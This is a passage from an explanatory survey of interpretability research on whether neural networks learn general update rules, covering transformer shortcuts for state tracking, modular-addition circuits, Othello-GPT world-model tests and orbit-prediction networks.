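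### Shortcuts: the right state without the steps

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a network that produces the right state after every input, but whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. They focus on shortcuts of limited width, because a wide enough network could memorise every possible sequence.

A light switch gives the simplest example. The state is on or off, and each input either toggles the switch (1) or does nothing (0). Suppose the switch starts off:

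| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | on | on | off | on | on | off |
| Toggles so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A recurrent network can compute each state from the previous one. A one-layer transformer can get the same states by counting. An attention head adds up all the inputs so far, and the MLP marks the switch as on if the total is odd. A probe could decode the state perfectly at every position, even though the transformer never computes a state from the previous one.

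The two procedures give the same answer for every sequence, but networks that learn them from examples tend to fail in different ways. An ordinary MLP has no built-in way to recognise odd numbers, so it must learn the answer for each total separately. In 100 random inputs, the total is usually near 50 and almost never reaches 90. Liu and colleagues' transformers lost accuracy when toggles were more or less common than in training, and sorting sequences by the number of toggles showed the same weakness. A recurrent network made no mistakes on the same tests.

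Counting works for the switch because the order of the inputs doesn't matter. When order matters, a network can combine updates before applying them to any state. Take three objects in a row, XYZ, and two actions: *a* swaps the first two objects and *b* swaps the last two. Doing *a* and then *b* turns XYZ into YZX, so together they move the first object to the end. Doing *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* repeats that move and gives ZXY. A network can work out the combined moves for all the pairs in parallel, without computing where any object is.

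Combining updates in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, covers 8 updates in three rounds and 64 in six. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can use this method to track any system with finitely many states, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence's length.

Six rounds would cover a 60-move Othello game, but the proof doesn't show how Othello-GPT could track the board this way, because the vectors in the construction grow with the number of states. A board of 64 squares with three possible contents has up to 3⁶⁴, or about 10³⁰, arrangements, while Othello-GPT's residual stream has 512 numbers. The network could use this shortcut only if the combined effect of several moves had a compact description. That seems difficult to achieve in Othello, where a move's effect depends on discs all along several lines.

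Some systems have even shallower shortcuts. For a piece that moves left or right along a corridor with a wall at each end, a network can find the last time the piece was against a wall and count the steps since then. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough, and they found attention heads in a trained network that locate the walls this way. At the other extreme, keeping track of five objects through arbitrary rearrangements almost certainly requires more layers for longer sequences. (The proof depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about the limits of shallow circuits.)

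*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts finite systems by how their updates interact. In the easiest class, later updates never change what an earlier one has written. Marking an Othello square as occupied is one such update. Progressively harder classes allow updates to overwrite values, then limited interaction between variables, and finally any interaction. Flipping discs involves interaction between squares, so it belongs to a harder class.

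Transformers can also learn shortcuts in practice. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 inputs from 19 systems. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every system, although training was unstable. They do not claim that the networks learned the constructions in their proofs.

The depth limit applies to a single pass through a network. A transformer that outputs each state before predicting the next can take that state as input on a later pass. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this, with attention weighted towards recent tokens, and these networks stayed accurate on longer sequences. Othello-GPT can't write down board states in this way because the only tokens it can output are moves.

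### Same task, same states, different procedures

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated which procedure a trained transformer uses. (This Li is not the one who introduced Othello-GPT.) They trained language models on sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers.

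They began by working out what several possible procedures would look like from outside. If a model applied one rearrangement per layer, a probe at layer 5 could decode the current order only for about the first five positions. If it combined rearrangements in pairs, the number of positions the probe could decode would double from layer to layer. Writing a₀ to a₇ for eight rearrangements, two of the positions would hold:

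| Rounds of combining | At position 3 | At position 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a₃ | a₇ |
| 1 | a₂a₃ | a₆a₇ |
| 2 | a₀a₁a₂a₃, the state at position 3 | a₄a₅a₆a₇ |
| 3 | unchanged | a₀ to a₇ combined, the state at position 7 |

Position 7 gets its state by combining the state at position 3 with four later rearrangements. It never uses the state at position 6, which a step-by-step update would require.

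Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step updating. Some models fitted the pairing procedure, which the researchers call associative. The rest first computed the parity of the final order, meaning whether an odd or even number of swaps produces it. With three objects, this narrows the six possible orders to three. These models then used a pairing procedure to find the right order among those that remained.

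In the second kind of model, a linear probe for parity succeeds from the early or middle layers onward. In the first kind, it fails at every layer or succeeds only at the last, even though the model gives the right order. The order determines the parity, but the model doesn't have to store parity in a form that a linear probe can read.

The researchers also changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and then restored the original activations at one layer, for every position up to some point. At deeper layers, they had to restore more positions to bring back the original answer, and the number grew roughly exponentially with depth, as pairing predicts. In the parity-first models, restoring too few positions at certain layers produced answers with the wrong parity.

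The models also failed differently on longer sequences. Each was accurate up to some length, usually close to the length of its training sequences, and then deteriorated sharply. Parity-first models got the parity right on longer sequences than they got the exact order right. Purely associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-first models did.

Small details of training, sometimes only the order of the data, can determine which procedure a model learns. Pythia models that had already trained on ordinary text mostly learned the associative procedure, while those that had not mostly learned the parity-first one. Training any of the models on parity first pushed it towards the parity-first procedure.

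So the task and the states to be decoded don't determine how a network computes those states. The two-way classification doesn't fully determine this either. Li and colleagues stress that a network could pass their tests without exactly following either procedure. They also suspect that the second stage of the parity-first models relies partly on memorisation, in which case these models combine a shortcut that works for every sequence with something closer to a list of cases.

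### Modular addition: an update rule found in the weights

The clearest case of a general update rule inside a trained network comes from arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. (Neel Nanda also led the work on mine/yours coding in Othello-GPT.) We can treat the first number as a state s and the second as an action a, which gives a system with 113 states and this update rule:

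s′ = s + a mod 113

The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised them but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network finds the answer. It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and stores the point's two coordinates, cos(ws) and sin(ws). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network then combines the coordinates of s and a:

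cos(w(s + a)) = cos(ws)cos(wa) − sin(ws)sin(wa)

sin(w(s + a)) = sin(ws)cos(wa) + cos(ws)sin(wa)

Geometrically, this turns the point for s through the angle wa. With k = 1, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and adding 20 turns the point by another 63.7 degrees. The total is 382.3 degrees, which is the same direction as 22.3 degrees, the position of 7. This is correct, since 120 − 113 = 7.

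Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(s + a − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On a single circle, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

The evidence for this account comes from several parts of the network:

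- The weights that convert MLP activations into scores match a combination of sines and cosines at these five frequencies, with an error below 0.55%.
- The MLP activations contain the predicted values of cos(w(s + a)) and sin(w(s + a)), which account for 93% to 98% of the variation along the relevant directions.
- Removing the five frequencies reduces the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improves its performance.
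- Replacing the network's own scores with the formula reduces its loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The last result is especially persuasive because it shows that the part of the scores the formula leaves out was mostly noise, so that part contains no important second method. The formula is also far shorter than a table of 12,769 answers and treats every state and action alike, so it is a general rule in the sense used for Othello.

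The network's rule for modular addition covers only a single step. Both numbers are in the input, so the network doesn't have to work out a hidden state first, and it never feeds its answer back in to add a third number. Its success is therefore compatible with the fixed-depth argument.

The network got its training pairs right from early on, first from memory and later by the rule, so its accuracy on those pairs couldn't show which it was using. Accuracy on unseen pairs was a late indicator of the rule. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles had formed before this accuracy rose sharply, while leftover memorisation was still interfering with the answers.

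### Disputes over the addition algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that they could learn different algorithms. A standard one-layer transformer behaved much like the one above, using what they call the Clock algorithm. When they fixed the attention so that it did not depend on the input, the network still placed the numbers on circles but combined them in another way, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

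A Pizza network starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points. Writing E for a point on the circle:

(E_s + E_a)/2 = cos(w(s − a)/2) × (cos(w(s + a)/2), sin(w(s + a)/2))

The second factor depends only on the sum, so every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The first factor depends on the difference between the numbers. If the numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, the first factor is zero and the midpoint is at the centre, so the network can't tell which line it belongs to, a problem that a Clock network doesn't have.

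The network with fixed attention has this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%, with failures at particular differences between the two numbers. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%. With one circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Networks with intermediate settings often switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other, and some used no circles.

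The Pizza algorithm resembles both a general rule and a set of heuristics. Each circle gives unreliable answers for some pairs of numbers, and other circles correct them, much as Othello-GPT's neurons correct each other's mistakes. But each circle applies the same procedure to all 59 numbers, while the neurons researchers have traced in Othello-GPT apply to particular squares.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. The dispute is therefore partly about the level of description. Two networks can share an abstract algorithm and still make different mistakes when someone removes a circle, so researchers need the finer description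 to predict an intervention's effects.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the idea from addition to other groups of reversible actions, including permutations. It proposes that networks learn these groups by representing each action as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned addition from images.

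*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks that learn modular multiplication also use only a few frequencies, which become visible when the numbers are arranged by exponent. According to the paper, these networks had seemed to use nearly every frequency because earlier analyses used the coordinates that suit addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents.

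Similarly, the neurons in the Othello network that no short description fits might be part of an orderly computation for which researchers have not yet found the right coordinates. But the multiplication result doesn't make this likely, because the multiplication network had already generalised to unseen pairs, which was independent evidence of a rule.

### Does each action act as one map?

On the addition circles, adding a is the same rotation for every s. Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, tests whether actions in other networks have a similarly uniform effect. For each action a, he fits a map of the form

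A_a(h) = W_a h + b_a

where h is the activation before the action, W_a is a matrix and b_a is a fixed shift. The result should match the network's real activation after the action. Yang fits the maps on some states and tests them on others. He then applies two maps in turn and compares the result with the activation after both actions.

A test like this could fail just because it is too strict, so Yang first tried it on artificial activations in which every action was a linear map. These passed with errors of around 10⁻⁸. He then distorted the activations. Using different coordinates for the held-out states raised the errors sharply, but smoothly bending the whole representation barely changed them. Of the 30 most distorted cases, 23 failed the test, one short of the target he had set in advance. The test can therefore identify a uniform map, but it misses some departures from one.

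Yang trained transformers with 3 to 85 million parameters on two small worlds. Each network predicted the final state from a starting state and up to six actions.

The first world has 120 states, one for each order of five objects, and ten actions that each swap two objects. All six of the medium and large networks learned the task, and their activations distinguished the right order of two actions from the reverse. But none had maps that worked on held-out states. The average error was 1.08 for the medium networks and 1.00 for the large ones, about the same as always predicting the average activation. In a follow-up analysis, the error was 0.26 on states used to fit the maps and 0.79 on held-out states.

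One possible explanation is that the networks give each of the 120 orders its own direction. A swap would still be a linear map from each direction to another, but fitting the map on some orders wouldn't show where it sends the rest. The maps extend to new orders only if the representation has parts that several orders share, such as "the red object is second". Yang doesn't establish that this is the reason, and replacing the maps with more flexible nonlinear ones didn't consistently help.

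The second world has 121 states, the squares of an 11×11 grid whose edges wrap around. The networks were over 99% accurate on the sequence lengths they had trained on, but the medium and large ones were about 7% accurate on sequences of seven to twelve actions. Yang therefore doesn't count this world as a fair test of networks that have learned the rule. Yet in all nine networks, the fitted maps perfectly separated pairs of actions whose order matters from pairs whose order doesn't. So a map can reproduce a real feature of U and still predict the next state badly.

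Yang also tested Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model, on short texts about filling and emptying containers of coloured liquid. The maps fitted single actions best at layers 4 and 16, but his interventions had no detectable effect on the output there. They did work at layers 28 and 36, although the maps fitted less well. At layer 28, applying the maps for two actions gave an error of 0.81. Applying only the second map gave 0.69, because filling a container replaces whatever it held before. The comparison matters because a method that ignored the first action would still get the final colour right.

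The networks may still have an update rule despite these failures. The maps link finished activations at one layer, but a network that combines actions in pairs never computes one finished state from the previous one. For the same reason, a success would show that the states are arranged so that these maps can link them, but not that the network applies the maps to move between states.

### Transition structure in untrained networks

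Some apparent evidence of an update rule comes from the data. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on sequences from a system with four hidden states. At each step, the system emits one of six symbols and moves to another state at random, with probabilities given by a fixed table, which is the system's update rule. X varied how clearly the symbols reveal the state but kept the table the same.

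He then sorted each network's activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and counted how often one followed another. These counts give an estimated transition table to compare with the true one. The figures below are Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two tables, so a lower figure means a closer match.

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled clusters | Random states |
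|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

In the first row, a network with random weights does almost as well as the trained networks, so the result is weak evidence that they learned the transition rule. It looks stronger when compared only with shuffled or random states. Training helps noticeably in the middle row, and the method detects nothing in the last row.

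Even the middle row is weak evidence about a rule inside the network. The sequences follow the true table, so any labels that track the hidden state closely enough will follow each other with about the right frequencies. A perfect list of the hidden states would reproduce the table without a network. The advantage of training therefore suggests that the trained activations track the state better, not that the network stores the transition probabilities. The same problem applies to boards decoded from Othello-GPT. If the probe is accurate at every move, the decoded boards will change as U requires because the games themselves follow U.

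X also intervened on the network by replacing the activation at one position with the average for a chosen state, then compared the network's prediction with the symbols that state emits. With clear symbols, the right average reduced the error from 0.785 to 0.323, and a wrong one increased it to 0.938. This shows that the network uses information about the state, but X measured the prediction at the same position, before the state had updated. Like the board edits in Othello-GPT, these interventions test how the state affects the output but do not test the update.

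### Evidence that would support an update rule

A claim that a network contains U must specify how the network applies it, because different procedures lead to different predictions. In a network that combines actions in pairs, editing the state at position 6 would have no effect on position 7, which reads from position 3 instead. A test that edits the board and then continues the game would therefore give a negative result even if the network tracked every state perfectly. A fairer test would replace the combined action for positions 4 to 7 with another and check that the final state changes correctly from many starting states.

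Tests on new cases are most informative when they use combinations of state and action that were left out of training. In modular addition, the training data included every number but only 30% of the pairs, so the network had to combine familiar numbers in new pairs to get the rest right. New sequences are weaker evidence when they consist mostly of steps that occurred in training, as new Othello games do.

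A network's mistakes can be more useful than its correct answers for identifying its procedure, because all successful procedures give the same correct answers. A network that counts toggles should make errors at unusual totals, one that uses the Pizza algorithm should make errors on opposite numbers, and one that tracks parity first should give answers with the right parity but the wrong order. A proposed procedure has strong support if it predicts which cases fail when researchers damage the network or test it beyond its training data. The support is stronger if researchers can replace part of the network with the procedure and get the same outputs.

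Researchers who cite a pattern in the activations as evidence need to repeat the analysis on an untrained network and on the raw inputs, and to check simpler explanations such as "only the last action matters". If their evidence is that they failed to find a rule, they need to show that the same method can find one in a network known to contain it. For Othello, this network could be a transformer with weights set by hand to apply a general flipping rule, if eight layers are enough to implement the rule.

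## Planetary orbits and unfamiliar games: accurate prediction without the underlying law

Researchers can also test whether a trained network has learned a rule by giving it a new task that the rule would make easy. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* on a network that predicts planetary orbits and on networks that predict Othello moves. The networks were accurate on their original tasks but often did badly on the new ones. Researchers disagree about whether this means the networks hadn't learned the rule.

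### Predicting positions and predicting forces

The state of a planet and its star consists of their positions, velocities and masses. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force changes the planet's velocity, and the velocity changes its position. The force is therefore an intermediate result in a Newtonian update rule, like the set of flipped discs in Othello.

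Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The transformer learned to predict the next position from a list of earlier ones, recorded every week or every six months. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

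The researchers then fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it further on a new task, using the eight planets of our solar system. They supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded points, and the network predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

### Reading a law from the predictions

To find out what law the predictions followed, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, then applied symbolic regression to its output. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits the data. The program received m₁, m₂, r and the predicted force at 1,000 points, and it could combine m₁, m₂ and r using addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. Newton's law is easy to write with these operations.

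The researchers repeated the search on five samples and got five formulas:

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance at all.

This tests the law because it measures how the predicted force changes with the masses and the distance. A probe for r would only test whether the network represents the right distance at each moment, and a network could do that and still predict a force that falls as 1/r.

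For comparison, Vafa and colleagues built what they call an oracle, a simple program that receives the true state. To predict a force, it finds the two most similar states among the labelled examples and averages their forces. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law in all five samples.

The oracle shows that the test can be passed, but it contains no law of gravitation, only a list of examples and a way of comparing states. A network could therefore pass without having a general rule. It could also fail despite having learned the law, if fine-tuning did not give it easy access to the state.

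The five formulas all describe one fine-tuned network, on different samples of points from the same test set. Vafa and colleagues write that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the differences are less surprising if no short formula fits the predictions, because the search could then easily settle on a different bad formula each time.

The comparison with the oracle is also not quite fair, because only the oracle received the masses. A planet is so much lighter than its star that its mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network can't infer the mass from the positions. Yet the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which varied by a factor of up to 10,000 between systems. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data.

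Two other results suggest that the missing masses don't explain everything. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass didn't matter, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their paths reveal the masses. This time symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which at least falls with distance but is still not Newton's law.

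### Does the network treat equal states alike?

The force test uses one function of the state. Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in some ways rather than others. If a network has learned to represent Othello games by their boards, it should apply a label learned for one sequence of moves to other sequences that reach the same board.

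To test this, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the same pretrained network each time.

For a small example, take the sequences E3, F3, F4 and F4, F3, E3, which reach the same board, and E3, D3, C3, which reaches a different one. Suppose that none of them is among the labelled examples and that four rounds of fine-tuning give these predictions:

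| Round | E3, F3, F4 | F4, F3, E3 | E3, D3, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two columns should always agree, because the board is the same, but in round 3 they don't. The first and last columns agree half the time, as expected for boards with unrelated random labels. If they nearly always agreed, the network would be treating two different boards as one.

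The probe produces one score for treating equal states alike and another for telling different states apart. Both are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The researchers tested five kinds of network, each trained on Othello games and also with random initial weights. (RNNs and LSTMs are recurrent networks, and the two Mamba designs also carry information forward from step to step.)

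| Network | Equal boards, untrained | Equal boards, trained | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on 20 million games made all five networks worse at telling different boards apart, and the transformer clearly so. It made every network except the transformer better at treating identical boards alike.

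The untrained transformer's high scores are suspicious, since it had not been trained on any games before fine-tuning. The choice of test sequences may explain them. The researchers used 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders, so that a network couldn't identify boards by which moves had occurred. But they also included the first one to nine moves of each opening. Most pairs of different boards in this set must therefore have different numbers of discs, and a network could distinguish those without tracking flips. An untrained transformer might do this if its attention heads combine earlier moves in a way that depends little on their order.

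Low scores on different boards can also have a harmless cause. If two boards differ by one disc, giving them the same label is a reasonable guess in most real tasks, but it lowers the network's score here.

The labels in the orbit version of the test were simple functions of positions, velocities and masses. The fine-tuned transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

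### Grouping boards by their legal moves

These results cast doubt on whether the networks have learned the rules and on how much they rely on the full state. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal, since that is all they need to predict the next move.

When networks were fine-tuned to output the whole board, their incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. This was especially clear for Mamba networks, which struggled to reproduce complete boards. Random mistakes would probably change the legal moves, since changing one disc usually did so in the board-editing benchmark. The networks' mistakes therefore seem to fall mostly on discs that don't affect which moves are legal next.

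The probe also gives some support to the idea that the trained transformer groups boards by their legal moves. It scored only 0.458 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves. But its score over all pairs was 0.624, so pairs with the same legal moves must be rare in the test, and grouping by legal moves can't explain why the overall score fell from 0.843.

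This is compatible with the success of board probes on Othello-GPT, because a network can represent the whole board without using it for a new task. The distinction matters for the update rule U because a disc that has no effect on the current legal moves may determine which discs flip three moves later. A network that kept only the legal moves would therefore soon make mistakes.

### Different routes to the same board

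An earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), introduced tests that look for such mistakes without fine-tuning. Predicting one legal move can be too easy a test. The paper's example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that gives each column a probability of one seventh makes a legal next move in more than 99% of states, even though it keeps no record of the board.

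Two boards can allow the same moves now and different ones later, so the researchers examine longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its moves a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. Their compression test takes two sequences that reach the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two sequences that reach different states. It finds the continuations that the network accepts after one but not the other, and compares them with the continuations that the rules allow after one but not the other.

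The researchers applied these tests to the synthetic and championship versions of Othello-GPT. In the table, precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
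| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They also let the networks play whole games while replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. When they replaced 10% of the moves at random, 97% of the synthetic version's games stayed legal throughout, compared with 5% of the championship version's games.

The synthetic version's results are good evidence that its output follows both U and the legality rule V, because a wrong flip would usually produce a wrong continuation sooner or later. They don't show how the network works out the flips. The inductive-bias probe instead tests how a network extends a few new labels, so a network can do well on one test and badly on the other.

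The compression test can find faults that other tests miss. One network was trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, generated as random walks through the street map. Nearly 100% of its predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time. Yet the network failed the compression test for half the states tested, accepting different continuations after two routes to the same place.

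The difference between the two versions of Othello-GPT is harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues suggest that the championship version probably memorised statistical patterns in its training games. But good players avoid bad moves, so a network trained on their games may learn to give a bad legal move a very low probability, which the compression test counts as rejecting the move. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) criticise the tests for depending on an arbitrary threshold and note that ordinary training on such games doesn't separate illegal moves from bad ones. The championship version also failed the experiment with replaced moves, which doesn't use the threshold.

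The amount of training data is another possible cause, because the championship version learned from far fewer games. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks and tested them against an opponent that tries to provoke illegal moves. No network was completely reliable. A network trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of games against the strongest opponent and in 67.3% against an opponent that moved at random. A network trained on only 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 95.4% of games against the random opponent.

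Networks trained on real chess games did better against the random opponent. Their failure rate was 82.3% after training on 500,000 high-quality games and 10.7% after training on 16 million games by human players. They may have had fewer chances to go wrong, since a good player beats a random one quickly. Even so, these results give no reason to think that learning from skilled play prevents a network from learning the rules.

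Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of their networks the board that a probe decodes has no causal role in choosing moves. But their probes read the last layer, and edits there have little effect even in Othello-GPT, which does use its board in earlier layers.

### What fine-tuning can miss

Fine-tuning changes the network that researchers want to examine. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this is why the orbit network seemed not to have learned a law. They repeated the experiment and found that fine-tuning substantially altered the deeper layers. According to their analysis, the network reduced its error by discarding quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relying on constants such as mass. This fits the formulas above, three of which leave out the distance. Relying on mass would also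 reduce the error effectively when masses vary much more than distances do.

Internò and colleagues instead left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to predict the force from its activations. They then applied symbolic regression to the probe's output and report recovering the inverse-square law, F ∝ 1/r². On systems outside the range of the training data, the correlation with the true values was above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

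Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making it look as if the original network had learned the physics when it had not. In one experiment, a network trained on simulations of exploding stars predicted them poorly, and the linear probe could not recover their energy. Full fine-tuning still reduced the average error to about 18%, though with a large spread.

The force result is a serious challenge to the negative finding, but it doesn't establish that the network uses Newton's law. For short time steps, the force on a planet divided by its mass is approximately

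(x_{t+1} − 2x_t + x_{t−1}) / Δt²

where x_t is the planet's position at step t and Δt is the time between steps. This is a weighted sum of three successive positions. If a network's activations contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next in linear form, a linear probe can find the force whether or not the network used it to make the prediction. To test that, researchers would have to change the force inside the network and check whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

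Vafa and colleagues also report a trial that supports the objection to fine-tuning, though they don't present it that way. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025, the positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten points. They asked for the missing values without saying that these were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models had almost certainly learned Newton's law, because physics texts are full of it, but they failed to recognise that it applied.

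Fine-tuning doesn't always miss what a network has learned, however. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to answer three questions about an Othello board, and the transformer that had already learned to predict moves did much better than one starting from random weights. It correctly identified whether black or white had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other transformer. When asked which half of the board held more black discs, it was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 85.5%. Earlier training on moves does therefore help a network learn about boards, even though the inductive-bias scores suggested otherwise.

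Vafa and colleagues combine the two inductive-bias scores by dividing the equal-board score by one minus the different-board score, and report that networks with better scores do better on these tasks. They give the sizes of the correlations with accuracy (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96) but not their signs. Calculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes but negative signs, so networks with better combined scores tended to do worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose combined score is about 23, while every other network's is below 5. The correlations therefore don't support using the probe to predict how well a network will adapt.

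Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, found a clearer link in networks that solve Rubik's Cubes. They explicitly trained some of the networks to predict the cube's state. For a fixed amount of fine-tuning, the accuracy of a probe for the state strongly predicted how much a network gained from later reinforcement learning. This is evidence that further training can make use of a decodable state, but it doesn't directly show whether the network has learned the rule for how a turn changes the cube.

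### Orbits without forces

The network may also not have needed forces to predict the orbits. If a planet on a circular orbit moves 10 degrees between observations, a program can predict its path forever by repeatedly turning the last position another 10 degrees around the star. Elliptical orbits are harder because the planet speeds up near the star, but a program can still fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. Johannes Kepler described orbits this way decades before Newton explained them with forces.

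Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a transformer can learn either method, depending on how many past positions it can use. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied shortcuts.) They trained networks on single planets orbiting a star of fixed mass and looked for the quantities each method requires.

- With only the last two positions available, a linear probe decoded the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the shape and orientation of the ellipse with only about 0.9.
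- With 100 positions available, the results were reversed. The probe decoded the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9.

The networks given more past positions also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which causes less error when a network fits a curve to many points than when it calculates each step from the last two. Since training rewards only accurate predictions, it should favor using the ellipse when a network is given many past positions.

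The original orbit network had a long history of positions to work from, but it also had to work with coarse coordinates. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). A straight line extended through the Earth's last two weekly positions misses the next position by about one bin. For Jupiter, the miss is less than a twentieth of a bin. In the weekly data, the effect of gravity on most planets is therefore too small to detect from a few neighbouring positions, so the network has to combine many of them.

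Liu and colleagues make the related criticism that each bin is a separate token, so the network has to learn which bins are next to each other. In the released network, the best linear map from the tokens' vectors to their true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became a set of blurred clouds. They argue that a network can't calculate a force without an accurate distance. But this network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it probably has an accurate map in later layers or in a nonlinear form.

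Liu and colleagues call the network given two positions Newtonian and the other a curve-fitter. Two positions determine the planet's velocity, and the next position depends on that velocity and the star's pull, so any accurate network of this kind must compute something equivalent to the force. It could use the formula 1/r² or many separate approximations for different distances. The linear probe doesn't distinguish between these methods, so the Newtonian label needs some caution. The researchers acknowledge that the probe provides only implicit evidence of a law.

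The second label may be too harsh. Fitting an ellipse and moving along it at the right speed is a single procedure that works for every planet in the data, so it would count as a general rule even though it contains no forces. The procedure would fail if a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse, but Newton's law would still apply.

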